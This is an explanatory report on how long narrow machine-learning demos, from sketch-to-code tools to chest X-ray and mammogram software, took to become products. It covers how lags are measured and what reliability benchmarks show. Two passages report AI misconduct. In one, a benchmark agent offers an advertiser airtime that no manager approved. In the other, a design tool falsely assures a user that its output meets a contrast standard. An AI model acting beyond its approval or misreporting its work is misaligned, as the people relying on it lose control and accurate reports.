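# How long narrow automation demos took to become deployed products

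## What counts as a demo, a product and the time between them

Between about 2015 and 2020, research groups and companies demonstrated machine-learning systems that each did one human task: turning a picture of a screen into the code that draws it, finding tumours on mammograms, reviewing contracts, driving a car, translating a page, or phoning a restaurant to book a table. These systems learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In tests from 2016 to 2018, they matched human experts on several of these tasks. Some systems reached the public within weeks, while others took most of a decade, or well over a decade counting from the earliest demonstration.

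Forecasters now use these histories to estimate how soon AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps by taking actions in software or in the world) will do paid work. The histories serve as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will go. For that, the dates have to mean the same thing in every case, and in published figures they often do not. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical AI systems often need three to five more years to spread after they reach human-level accuracy in research. The first period is counted from a product's release and the second from a research result.

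### Four milestones

Four dates are enough to describe most cases.

| Milestone | Meaning | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| First working demo | Earliest dated public evidence of a system doing the core task on inputs absent from its training | A dated paper, recording or eyewitness report |
| First commercial release | Date on which outsiders could first buy or use a product that does the demonstrated task | Regulators' databases, release notes, price lists; an announcement of a future product does not count |
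| Unattended use | Use in which results take effect without a person reviewing each one | An authorisation or operating record that leaves out the reviewer |
| Routine use | Use as an ordinary way of doing the task in a stated market | A count or survey, with the share where someone has measured it |

A lag is the time between two of these milestones, and it means little unless both are named. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the same process into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion.

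Many products spend years between the second and third milestones, in checked use, where a person reviews each result before it takes effect. Some products are only partly past this stage. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, is called "autonomous" because no physician reviews the images at the point of care. But an eye specialist examines patients with positive results afresh, so the program works fully unattended only for patients with negative results, who go home without a doctor having looked at their pictures.

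Routine use is the hardest of the four to date. IDx-DR's manufacturer reports more than 1,000 clinics, but without a total to compare that number with. Permission to sell is even weaker evidence of routine use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the FDA's main route to market requires only "substantial equivalence" to an existing device. A clearance date shows when a company may start selling a device, but not whether hospitals use it or whether patients do better when they do.

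### Once, and every time

A demo has to work only once, but the other milestones, especially unattended use, depend on how often the system works. The usual test results are a poor guide to that. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. Bengio and colleagues list reasons why these scores overstate how well systems work in practice: the test questions may have been in the training data, and a system that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. Even if a 90% score is accurate, it doesn't show whether the system always fails on the same tasks, which users can learn to avoid, or could fail on any task.

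Repeating a task shows whether a system can do it reliably or only some of the time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a simulated working day in an office job, with 100 tasks across 60 occupations, and ran every task three times. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3) and 50.0% all three times (pass^3).

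The agent completed half of the tasks in all three runs and failed 16% in all three, so its successes must cluster in certain tasks. If every task had given it the same 68.2% chance of success, with each run independent, pass@3 would have been 1 − (1 − 0.682)³, about 97%, and pass^3 would have been 0.682³, about 32%. The measured figures are much closer together. A demo of one successful run would mislead on the remaining 34% of tasks, where results varied between runs. In one of these, the agent played a television programming director after a network broadcast had displaced an advertiser's show. One run passed every check and would have made a flawless demo. In the other two, the agent offered the advertiser replacement airtime that the sales manager had not approved.

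The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, so the 50% figure is not an estimate of how well an agent would do in ordinary office work. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also found a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In ten attempts per task, an agent that operates a computer as a person would succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. The agent lacked what *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls outcome consistency, meaning that repeated attempts at the same task consistently succeed or consistently fail.

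Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has a rule of thumb for how much work it takes to turn a demo into a product. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work again. By his own loose count, his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. This is a practitioner's impression that nobody has measured across fields, but it explains how a system can look finished years before anyone trusts it to run unsupervised.

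### Why one figure hides more than it shows

Medical researchers have faced the same problem of choosing start and end points. A common claim is that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found three estimates of 17 years, each for a different interval. The first ran from original research to implementation, the second traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of papers, and the third ran from a drug's discovery to its sale. The first was a sum of single studies of different phases, one of which gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Using that full range made the total 17 to 23 years. Few of the 23 papers they collected were comparable, and only one had use in practice as its endpoint.

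The choice of endpoint can multiply the measured lag by eight. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) found that papers on subjects such as fairness and privacy took about one year on average to turn up in a public code repository and more than eight to turn up in a patent.

The choice of starting point matters as much, as the history of IDx-DR shows. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. Ten years earlier, according to the review *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases*, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had published one of the first tests of automated detection, with 84% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the program catches) and 64% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). In 2016 an almost identical predecessor of the final program reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set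 of images. The trial in ordinary clinics enrolled its first patients in January 2017.

The lag to authorisation is ten years from the first published test, about two from the expert-level score, and fifteen months from the start of the public trial. All three are correct, but the ten-year figure includes the time it took to make the program good, while the two shorter ones mostly measure the time it took to prove that it worked and get it approved. The 2016 score was also somewhat less impressive than it seemed. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports 87% sensitivity in the clinics, where staff with four hours' training took the pictures and the experts who set the standard worked from wider, stereoscopic ones. When a weak early system is followed by an expert-level one, each needs its own date.

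### Awkward dates

This report relies on dated public evidence because memory is unreliable for dates. Electrek (2025) quoted Karpathy as saying he had a perfect half-hour ride around Palo Alto in a Google self-driving car in 2013. Four months later, Karpathy told Patel about what seems to be the same ride and placed it in "2014 or something like that". A one-year error is serious when the lag is only two or three years. Public evidence can still make development look quicker than it was, because a company may have had the system running in private long before showing it publicly.

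The lag from demo to product can be negative. Marcus, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Regulatory approval of new medical devices*, took new devices from the first clinical study of each and looked them up in the FDA's databases. Of the 99 devices that had clearance or approval, 43 had it before the study appeared in print. Their lags should stay negative in the data, since rounding them up to zero would hide the fact that some products reach the market before the public evidence for them.

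Products often do less than the demo did. In that case the release date counts only for what the product does within its operating limits, the stated conditions (places, inputs, users) outside which it is not meant to work. IDx-DR is authorised for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, so its authorisation date counts for retinopathy screening in that group, not for eye examinations in general. In the trial, the program did not flag 6 of the 11 patients with enlarged optic discs, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it was not designed to look for them. If a product does only an easier, related task, the demonstrated task counts as unreleased, even if the product is named after it.

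For a withdrawn product, this report records both the release date and the withdrawal date, so that the failure is neither left out nor counted as a success. For the same reason, Marcus and colleagues searched separately for devices that makers had discontinued or recalled.

### Cases that go missing

People remember the slow cases. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) opens with failed forecasts for self-driving cars. *Business Insider* expected 10 million on the road by 2020, and Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million within a year. The episode became the standard warning about AI demos. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving is "where I get a lot of my intuitions", but allowed that the gap between demo and product is widest where failure is most serious. A translation feature quietly added to an app gives people no such story to remember. A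 list of cases drawn from memory will therefore make the usual lag between demo and product look too long.

Leaving out demos that never became products distorts the measured lags in the other direction, and the two errors may not cancel out. *The translational chasm in machine learning for triple-negative breast cancer* counted 394 studies that developed a model for this type of cancer, 24 that tested one on past patients' records and 9 registered trials on new patients. Some of the 394 may yet get further, but a history that works backwards from products on sale will miss nearly all of them and measure lags only for the systems that reached the market.

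Sampling devices at the start of the process, as Marcus and colleagues did, solves the second problem. They collected 218 new devices from clinical studies of 2000 to 2004 and checked their status in August 2015. Among the 99 that reached the US market, the median lag from study to approval was two months. The other 119 had no approval on record after more than ten years. Fewer than half of all 218 were approved, so the median lag for the full group is longer than the ten years of follow-up. Some of the 119 may have been sold in Europe, which the FDA's records would not show. Of the devices from industry alone, 58% were approved, against 11% of those from universities alone.

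A case that has not yet reached a milestone is censored, meaning that only its minimum lag is known. For example, a system that appeared in 2018 and still needs a person to check it in late 2026 has a lag to unattended use of at least eight years. In Morris and colleagues' collection, one study of research projects awaiting publication rightly gives the upper end of its range as infinity for projects with negative or inconclusive results. Dropping censored cases or treating their minimum lags as final shortens the average.

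Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, avoids both mistakes. At each point in time, it calculates what fraction of the cases still waiting reach the milestone. A censored case counts for as long as it was observed and then leaves the calculation. The method assumes that cases that leave are as likely to reach the milestone as those that stay. This is reasonable for a product still under development but wrong for one its maker has abandoned, so withdrawn products need to be marked separately.

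The cases compared here all start from demos shown between 2015 and 2020, though most had predecessors; Karpathy dates the first self-driving demos to the 1980s. These demos are recent enough for the systems to share much of their technology, and by December 2026 each system has had between six and twelve years to reach a market. For the later ones that is less than the ten years Marcus and colleagues thought necessary, so some of the long lags will be minimums. The set includes fast cases, such as translation and code completion, and slow ones, such as driving and medical imaging. Each case needed documents that date its milestones, which favours systems that made progress towards deployment. The set can therefore help explain why some gaps were short and others long, but it cannot show what share of all demos became products.

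## Turning interface sketches into code

Most apps and websites start as a drawing. A designer sketches a screen on paper or a whiteboard, redraws it in a design program, and passes the picture to a programmer, who writes the code that puts the same buttons and text boxes on a real screen. More than six years passed between the first system that learned to do the programmer's part from examples and a mass-market product that did it, and that product did not grow out of the early systems. That seems long for a task where a misplaced button hurts nobody, no regulator has to approve the software, and the designer can see at a glance whether the result resembles the drawing.

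### From screenshots to layouts

Researchers had worked on the problem before 2017. *sketch2code* (Robinson, 2018), a bachelor's dissertation at the University of Bristol, reviewed several attempts, including SILK, which turned digital drawings into application code, and REMAUI, which rebuilt mobile apps from screenshots. These systems relied on hand-written rules for recognising shapes, and a programmer had to add new rules for every new kind of element. The lags below are counted from May 2017, when a system called pix2code first learned the task from examples. Counting from REMAUI would make them longer.

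In *pix2code*, Beltramelli (2017) trained a neural network to turn a screenshot into code that would draw the same screen. The network writes one token, a single word or bracket of code, at a time. The program resizes the screenshot to 256 by 256 pixels, and an image network reduces it to 1,024 numbers. A language network processes the previous 48 tokens. It is an LSTM, a type of network that can hold information over a long sequence, which is necessary because a bracket that opens near the top of a page may not close until dozens of tokens later. A decoder, also an LSTM, combines the two results and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program adds the most likely token to the code, moves the 48-token window along by one, and repeats the process until the decoder picks an end marker.

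At this stage, the network outputs text in a small layout language that Beltramelli invented, which covers only the elements on a screen and how they nest. An ordinary compiler then translates this text into a layout for iOS, Android or the web. The small vocabulary made the learning problem manageable, but it also meant the network could not produce anything the language had no word for.

No public collection of screenshots with matching code existed, so Beltramelli wrote a program to generate random screens, then trained the network on 1,500 of them for each platform and tested it on 250 new ones. With greedy search, which takes the likeliest token at each step, the network got 22.7% of tokens wrong for iOS, 22.3% for Android and 12.1% for the web. The "over 77%" accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the iOS result. Keeping five candidate sequences instead of one, a standard way to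 improve such output, raised the Android error to 40.9%.

The test screens averaged between 57 and 96 tokens, depending on the platform, so the token error rate works out to roughly 12 to 15 wrong tokens per screen. Some were only a wrong colour or button style, but a programmer would still have had to make about a dozen corrections on a typical screen, and might have been quicker starting from scratch.

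Even those figures overstate how useful the system was for real work. pix2code took clean screenshots as input and had not been trained on sketches. It ignored the words on buttons and labels, which the compiler filled with random text. Every test screen came from the same generator as the training screens, and Robinson reported a year later that pix2code could not generalise to real-world examples. Beltramelli called the published dataset a toy in a HackerNoon post and wrote that the system had worked "in a controlled environment", with a lot more work to do before it could meet real requirements. pix2code only just counts as a working demo, on the grounds that the test screens were new to the network.

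### Reading actual drawings

In the same year, the home-rental company Airbnb showed a system that did read sketches. Its design technologists reasoned in *Sketching Interfaces* that, since software can tell thousands of handwritten Chinese characters apart, it should be able to recognise drawings of the 150 standard components in Airbnb's design system, the catalogue of parts from which the company builds its screens. They made a prototype with about a dozen hand-drawn components as training data, some open-source learning algorithms and a little code to put the matching component on a web page. The prototype wrote very little code because it looked up parts that Airbnb's engineers had already built. The demonstration was public by 25 October 2017, when The Next Web published *Airbnb built an AI that turns design sketches into product source code*, which includes a video of an early version.

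Microsoft followed on 27 August 2018 with Sketch2Code, which anyone could try on a website. Microsoft's *Turn your whiteboard sketches to working code in seconds with Sketch2Code* (2018) sets out a chain of separate programs:

1. The user uploads a photograph of a hand-drawn screen.
2. An image model, which Microsoft had trained on drawings with the buttons, text boxes and pictures tagged, finds each element and its position.
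3. A handwriting recognition service reads the words inside each element.
4. A layout algorithm works out from the positions how to arrange everything in a grid.
5. An HTML generator fills in the grid with HTML, the language of web pages.

The handwriting step let Sketch2Code put the right words on the page, which pix2code could not do. But adding a new kind of element meant collecting and tagging more drawings of it. Such limits were normal at the time. Robinson's system recognised five symbols: images, titles, paragraphs, buttons and input boxes. The dissertation describes it as the first attempt to go from a paper sketch to code, although it came seven months after Airbnb's.

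Neither company turned its system into a product. Airbnb described its work as an ongoing exploration, and there is no sign that it ever offered the system to outsiders. Two people who had made up Airbnb's design tools team later founded Noya, which sold a tool that turned wireframes (bare outline drawings of a screen) into designs and code from $8.40 a month. But Noya's users assembled their wireframes on screen from ready-made blocks, so the tool didn't need to recognise hand-drawn sketches.

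Microsoft published the source code of Sketch2Code and then largely left it alone. The newest change in the *Sketch2Code* folder, dated 29 May 2019, adds a missing full stop to the instructions. A tutorial version in Microsoft's (2018) online collection for developers was last updated in September 2019. Microsoft offered the public website as an experiment for developers to learn from and did not sell it, though one could argue that the site was itself a release, ten months after Airbnb's demonstration.

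### Uizard sells something else

Only pix2code led to a company. Beltramelli and three co-founders built Uizard around it and opened an invitation-only beta in 2018. Beltramelli expected designers and developers to use it. In Uizard's *Democratizing the design process*, he recounts that the people who kept coming back were mostly start-up founders, product managers, consultants and marketing teams, and he calls his first idea of the market "very naïve". The company changed its pitch to target people who could not design.

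Uizard opened to the public on 10 February 2021. Tech Brew (2021) reported a waiting list of 120,000 at launch. Uizard's launch post describes the same 120,000 people as having joined the private beta, but a founder interview on Feedough says they signed up for the waiting list, so it is unclear how many had used the software.

Unlike pix2code, Uizard's product turned hand-drawn sketches into what VentureBeat called editable screens, which are mock-ups whose parts the user can move, restyle and replace. The February 2021 version took the colours, fonts and general style from a screenshot and applied them to the user's own project. At launch the company advertised designs and did not mention code. This choice made commercial sense, and it probably lowered the standard the software had to meet, because a user can drag a misplaced button in a mock-up to the right place. Fixing a mistake in code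 takes a programmer, whom Uizard's customers often did not have.

By its own count, Uizard had more than 3 million professional users worldwide when Miro, which makes online whiteboards, took it over in May 2024. That total does not show how many of them ever uploaded a sketch. By then, sketches were no longer the main attraction. Autodesigner, which makes designs from a typed description, launched in June 2023, according to Product Hunt's *Uizard* page. A year later, Miro introduced Autodesigner's successor as a combination of ChatGPT-style conversation and Uizard's editor.

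### A notebook sketch and GPT-4

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI showed its new language model, GPT-4, to an online audience. Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, photographed a website mock-up he had scribbled in a notebook, and GPT-4 converted it into a site in HTML and JavaScript, which makes web pages respond to clicks. GPT-4 also answered a tax question from 16 pages of the US tax code and explained why a drawing of a squirrel photographing a nut was funny. All three tasks used the same general ability to take in text and pictures and write text, which includes the code for a web page.

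Subscribers to ChatGPT could use GPT-4 that same day, but only with text. In *GPT-4*, OpenAI called image input a research preview and said it was preparing the feature with a single partner. On 25 September 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced that paying users would get image input over the following two weeks. One of them soon repeated Brockman's demo. 80 Level reported that a rough drawing of a landing page became code for a similar page on the first attempt, with the elements slightly out of position.

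OpenAI reported that it prepared the image feature by having outside testers probe it for risks in areas such as extremism and scientific expertise, and by restricting what the model would say about people in photographs. Turning sketches into websites was harmless, but the same feature accepted any picture, so this use had to wait for the checks on the others.

Other companies could then build on the model quickly. OpenAI opened image input to programmers in November 2023 through its API, an interface that lets other software call the model. The next day Sawyer Hood, an engineer at the design-software company Figma, posted a video of a small program that sent a drawing to the model and displayed the website that came back. Ruiz's company, tldraw, makes a drawing canvas for web pages. In *make real, the story so far*, he recounts that tldraw copied Hood's code the next morning and had a public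 version, Make Real, running within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. The user draws an interface and presses a button, and a working page appears on the canvas beside the drawing. The user can then scribble corrections on the page and press the button again. Because the drawing program cannot read the contents of the embedded page, it sends the model the page's previous HTML along with the corrections.

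tldraw trained no model and tagged no drawings to do this. The first release was also so popular that it broke at once, when it hit OpenAI's limit on requests, and tldraw had to ask users to supply their own access keys.

### Products since 2023

By then, the web-hosting company Vercel was already selling v0, a tool that generated interfaces from text. SiliconANGLE's *Vercel announces the beta of v0* (2023) dates its wider release to 11 October 2023. Users described an interface and received code to copy into their own projects, with paid plans from $10 to $50 a month. Vercel's *What will you ship?* reports that 100,000 people had joined the waiting list in three weeks, and lists turning images into code as a planned feature. By 2025, v0 had a model that also accepted images, according to Neowin's *Vercel releases first AI model for v0, now in beta*.

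Google released Stitch as a standalone experiment on 20 May 2025. With a single upload button, it could do what all the earlier demonstrations had done. *From idea to app* (Nallatamby, Benard and El-Husseini, 2025) invited users to upload a whiteboard sketch, a screenshot or a rough wireframe and get back either a Figma design or front-end code, the code for the part of a program that users see. Ten months later, *Introducing “vibe design” with Stitch* (Banks, 2026) suggested skipping the wireframe and starting from a business objective or the feeling a design should give its users.

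There is no clear leader in late 2026, or at least nobody has published comparable usage figures. The serious contenders include Figma's generator, Figma Make, and Anthropic's Claude Design, which was still in beta in October according to Digital Matters' *What Is Claude Design?* (2026). Claude Design can work from an organisation's imported design system, much as Airbnb's prototype worked from Airbnb's. In June, Anthropic connected it more closely to its coding agent (Bonifacic, *Anthropic's design assistant now works better with its coding agent*, 2026). DesignEng Index's *Design-to-code tools, tracked weekly* (2026) followed 35 tools in October 2026 and listed 15 more in its "graveyard", including Visily, which was due to close at the end of that month.

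People still check what these tools produce. For Fello AI's *Best AI for UI Design (2026)* (2026), a reviewer gave ChatGPT, Claude Design, Gemini, Stitch and Figma Make the same written brief for an iPhone home screen, and four of the five returned a usable first draft. One tool's screen came with an assurance that its text met an accessibility standard requiring a contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1, but a button in the dark version had a ratio of 2.8 to 1. The test used one brief and no sketch, so it is too small to rank the tools, but it shows the limits of checking by eye. Anyone can see that a button is missing, but poor contrast is harder to spot, and a security flaw in the code behind the button does not show on the screen.

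### The lags

The table gives the time from each demo to two later releases. The first is Uizard's public launch, the earliest dated product release in the pix2code line, though Uizard sold mock-ups. The second is ChatGPT's image input, the first mass-market product that clearly turned pictures into code. A smaller vendor may have sold that ability earlier, in which case the figures in the last column are too high.

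| Demo | Task shown | To Uizard's launch, February 2021 (mock-ups) | To ChatGPT's image input, September 2023 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pix2code, May 2017 | Screenshot to code | 3 years 9 months | 6 years 4 months |
| Airbnb, October 2017 | Sketch to code | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 11 months |
| Sketch2Code, August 2018 | Sketch to code | 2 years 5 months | 5 years 1 month |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Sketch to code | Not applicable | 6 months |

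The Uizard column does not count as a release of any of these demos, because a product must do the demonstrated task to qualify. It still shows that a well-placed team led by the inventor took 3 years 9 months to get from pix2code to something the public would use. The private beta came between about 8 and 19 months after the paper.

The six months from GPT-4's demo to a public sketch-reading product are also a minimum. OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months adjusting the model before announcing it, so the time from a trained GPT-4 to that product was more like a year. Programmers who wanted to build the ability into their own software waited almost eight months from the demo. The podcast Latent Space dates general access from that point and describes the March demo as "largely inaccessible" until then.

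Nobody has dated the two later milestones, unattended use and routine use. v0's users received a first version to edit and develop further, and Make Real's users look at each page as it appears, so people still check the output of both products. DesignEng Index's *Week of Nov 16 to 22, 2026* (2026) records that Vercel was adding spending caps for companies that buy v0 for whole teams. This suggests ordinary business use, but the source does not give the share of designers or programmers who use v0.

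### Matured or overtaken

pix2code arguably matured into a product. The same founder carried it into a company, Uizard, and wrote on HackerNoon that the central idea was unchanged, a pipeline that converts pixels into sequences of characters, whether iOS code or a design file. Millions of people went on to use Uizard's product. But the company had moved away from finished code before its public launch, and by 2024 its newest feature was a conversation modelled on ChatGPT's. Generating code from a picture, the part of the original demonstration that had caught people's attention, reached the mass market through a different company and a different kind of model.

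Beltramelli foresaw much of this. The 2017 paper recommends a bigger model, far more training data and attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter for each output. It also proposes gathering screenshots and HTML from the web, which Beltramelli thought could one day automate web interfaces completely. GPT-4 is close to what the paper proposed, but the project lacked the money to build anything like it. pix2code had 109 million adjustable parameters and learned from 1,500 generated screens per platform, while OpenAI and Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, designed a supercomputer together to train GPT-4 and its predecessors. The market for wireframing tools would not have paid for that, but the general market for language models did, and the resulting models could write interface code among many other things.

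Airbnb and Microsoft stopped, and Uizard sold a related product, so most of the six years were not spent refining the 2017 demos. The task depended on general models, which none of the three companies was developing. Someone tracking Sketch2Code's progress in 2018, one tagged element at a time, could not have used it to predict the September 2023 date. If general models of this quality had arrived in 2020 or 2028, the lag would have been years shorter or longer, even with the same demos.

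When comparing this case with others, the lag depends on whether it is measured for the task or for a particular system. The task has a lag of about six years, which is the relevant figure for a forecaster who wants to know when software will do a certain job. The systems from Airbnb and Microsoft have no lag to measure, because their makers dropped them before release.

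## Reading X-rays and mammograms

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. His remark appears in a 2021 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *AI promised to revolutionize radiology but so far its failing*. Hinton had done as much as anyone to develop deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

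The forecast about accuracy has held up better than the advice about training. Within about two years, networks were matching radiologists in tests on single findings. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The makers of radiology software stuck with it, while the companies that demonstrated sketch-to-code systems dropped theirs or sold something else. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 radiology products, but nearly all of them still need a doctor to read the image too.

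### CheXNet and its critics

The best-known demonstration came in November 2017. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that a network built at Stanford University detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. According to Stanford News (2017), the team beat the best published results on ten chest conditions within a week, and on all fourteen in the collection in just over a month.

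The Stanford team could move so quickly because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had just released 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for up to 14 conditions. A program had produced the labels by searching the original radiologists' reports for words such as "pneumonia" and for phrases that ruled a condition out, and no doctor had rechecked the images. The team took a 121-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, and trained the network on 98,637 of them to estimate the probability of pneumonia.

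Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, then marked 420 X-rays that the network had not seen. The researchers had no laboratory result to say which patients really had pneumonia, so they treated each reader's answers in turn as the truth and scored the other readers against them. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a reader's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the reader finds):

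F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the four radiologists averaged 0.387, though one of them scored 0.442. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, 0.005 to 0.084, barely excluded zero.

The scores measure how much the readers agreed, which is weaker evidence of skill than how often they were right. They are low because radiologists often disagree about pneumonia, which looks like several other conditions on an X-ray. A network that has learned the average habits of many radiologists can agree with each of them more than they agree with one another, and still share their mistakes. Neither the radiologists nor the network saw the patient's history or a side view, which radiologists normally use, and Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view.

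*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) reports a radiologist's check of the labels in the NIH collection, using 50 images for each label. On a generous reading, 60% of the "pneumonia" images could plausibly show pneumonia, and by a standard closer to clinical practice 50% did. The labels for emphysema, a form of lung damage, were right for only 14% of images on the generous reading. The text search had confused it with subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. Of the images labelled as showing a collapsed lung, 80% contained a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, and in many of those the lung no longer looked collapsed. A network could score well on that label by learning to recognise the tube.

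These errors weaken CheXNet's results on the 14 conditions more than its comparison with radiologists. The 14-condition test was scored against the same faulty labels, so a network that reproduced the errors would be marked correct. For the pneumonia comparison, the four radiologists wrote new labels.

A year later the Stanford group ran a better test. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a successor network, CheXNeXt, with nine radiologists, using the majority vote of three other chest specialists as the reference. It measured AUC, the probability that a reader ranks a randomly chosen image with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On pneumonia the network scored 0.851 and the radiologists 0.823, a gap that chance could easily produce. Across all 14 conditions the network was better on one, worse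 on three and statistically level on ten, a weaker result than the earlier claim of "better than radiologists". It trailed the radiologists most on emphysema (0.704 against 0.911), the condition with the worst labels in Oakden-Rayner's check. The network read the 420 images in 1.5 minutes, and the radiologists took 240 minutes.

### Images from other hospitals

Both Stanford tests used images from the same collection as the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

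| Training images from | New images from the same source | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Accuracy fell in all five comparisons, and in three of them by more than chance would explain. In the other two, a network trained on data from a single source was tested on the Indiana collection, which had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop. These two results are therefore weak evidence that the network works well on data from other sources.

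The network trained on both collections scored highest on new images from the same hospitals and lost the most on images from elsewhere, because it could use the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the combined images. Networks could learn to do this, since they correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either place. To test the idea, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Training on these sets raised the networks' scores on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

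A developer can reduce this problem by training on images from many hospitals, but a buyer still has to check the software on its own patients. *Works in Progress* reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Among products in 2024 whose makers stated the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one. Newer models still have this problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammogram software in Britain's National Health Service, found that the software caught 54.1% of cancers on stored images, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset the score at which it flags a patient because the incoming images differed from the stored ones.

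### Mammogram software that spread without helping

Radiologists had seen software succeed in tests and disappoint in clinics before. In the 1990s developers produced computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) for a radiologist to look at again. In trials, radiologists were more accurate with the software than without it. The FDA approved it in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay $7 extra for each screening mammogram that a radiologist read with it. By 2010, about twelve years after it first went on sale, radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms.

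*Works in Progress* describes an analysis of 430,000 screening mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) software, doctors carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancers. Researchers who pooled ten trials and seventeen studies found that CAD raised the number of women called back for further tests by 10%, but not the number of cancers found. Using a second radiologist instead increased the number of cancers found and slightly reduced callbacks.

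One reason seems to be that doctors relied on the software's marks. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists who read mammograms with the marks found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without them found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, which suggests that readers assumed unmarked films showed no cancer. Laboratory tests may also be poor guides to clinical work in general. Researchers found almost no correlation between 27 mammogram readers' accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy on real patients. That finding weakens the evidence from every study that compares software with radiologists on a fixed set of images, including CheXNet's.

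Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) uses the episode as the precedent for a wider problem, in which good laboratory results fail to predict what happens to patients, and adds that CAD may have harmed some patients. Anyone timing automation by counting users in 2010 would have judged CAD a success, but the 74% adoption rate mostly reflected the fact that Medicare paid for the software.

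### Two large tests in screening programmes

The newer mammogram software has stronger evidence behind it, because researchers have tried it in working screening programmes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to Sweden's standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with low and intermediate scores, two read those with high scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader.

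The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The researchers wanted to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than with two readers. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with two readers, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20.

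ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That figure comes from 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, and the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

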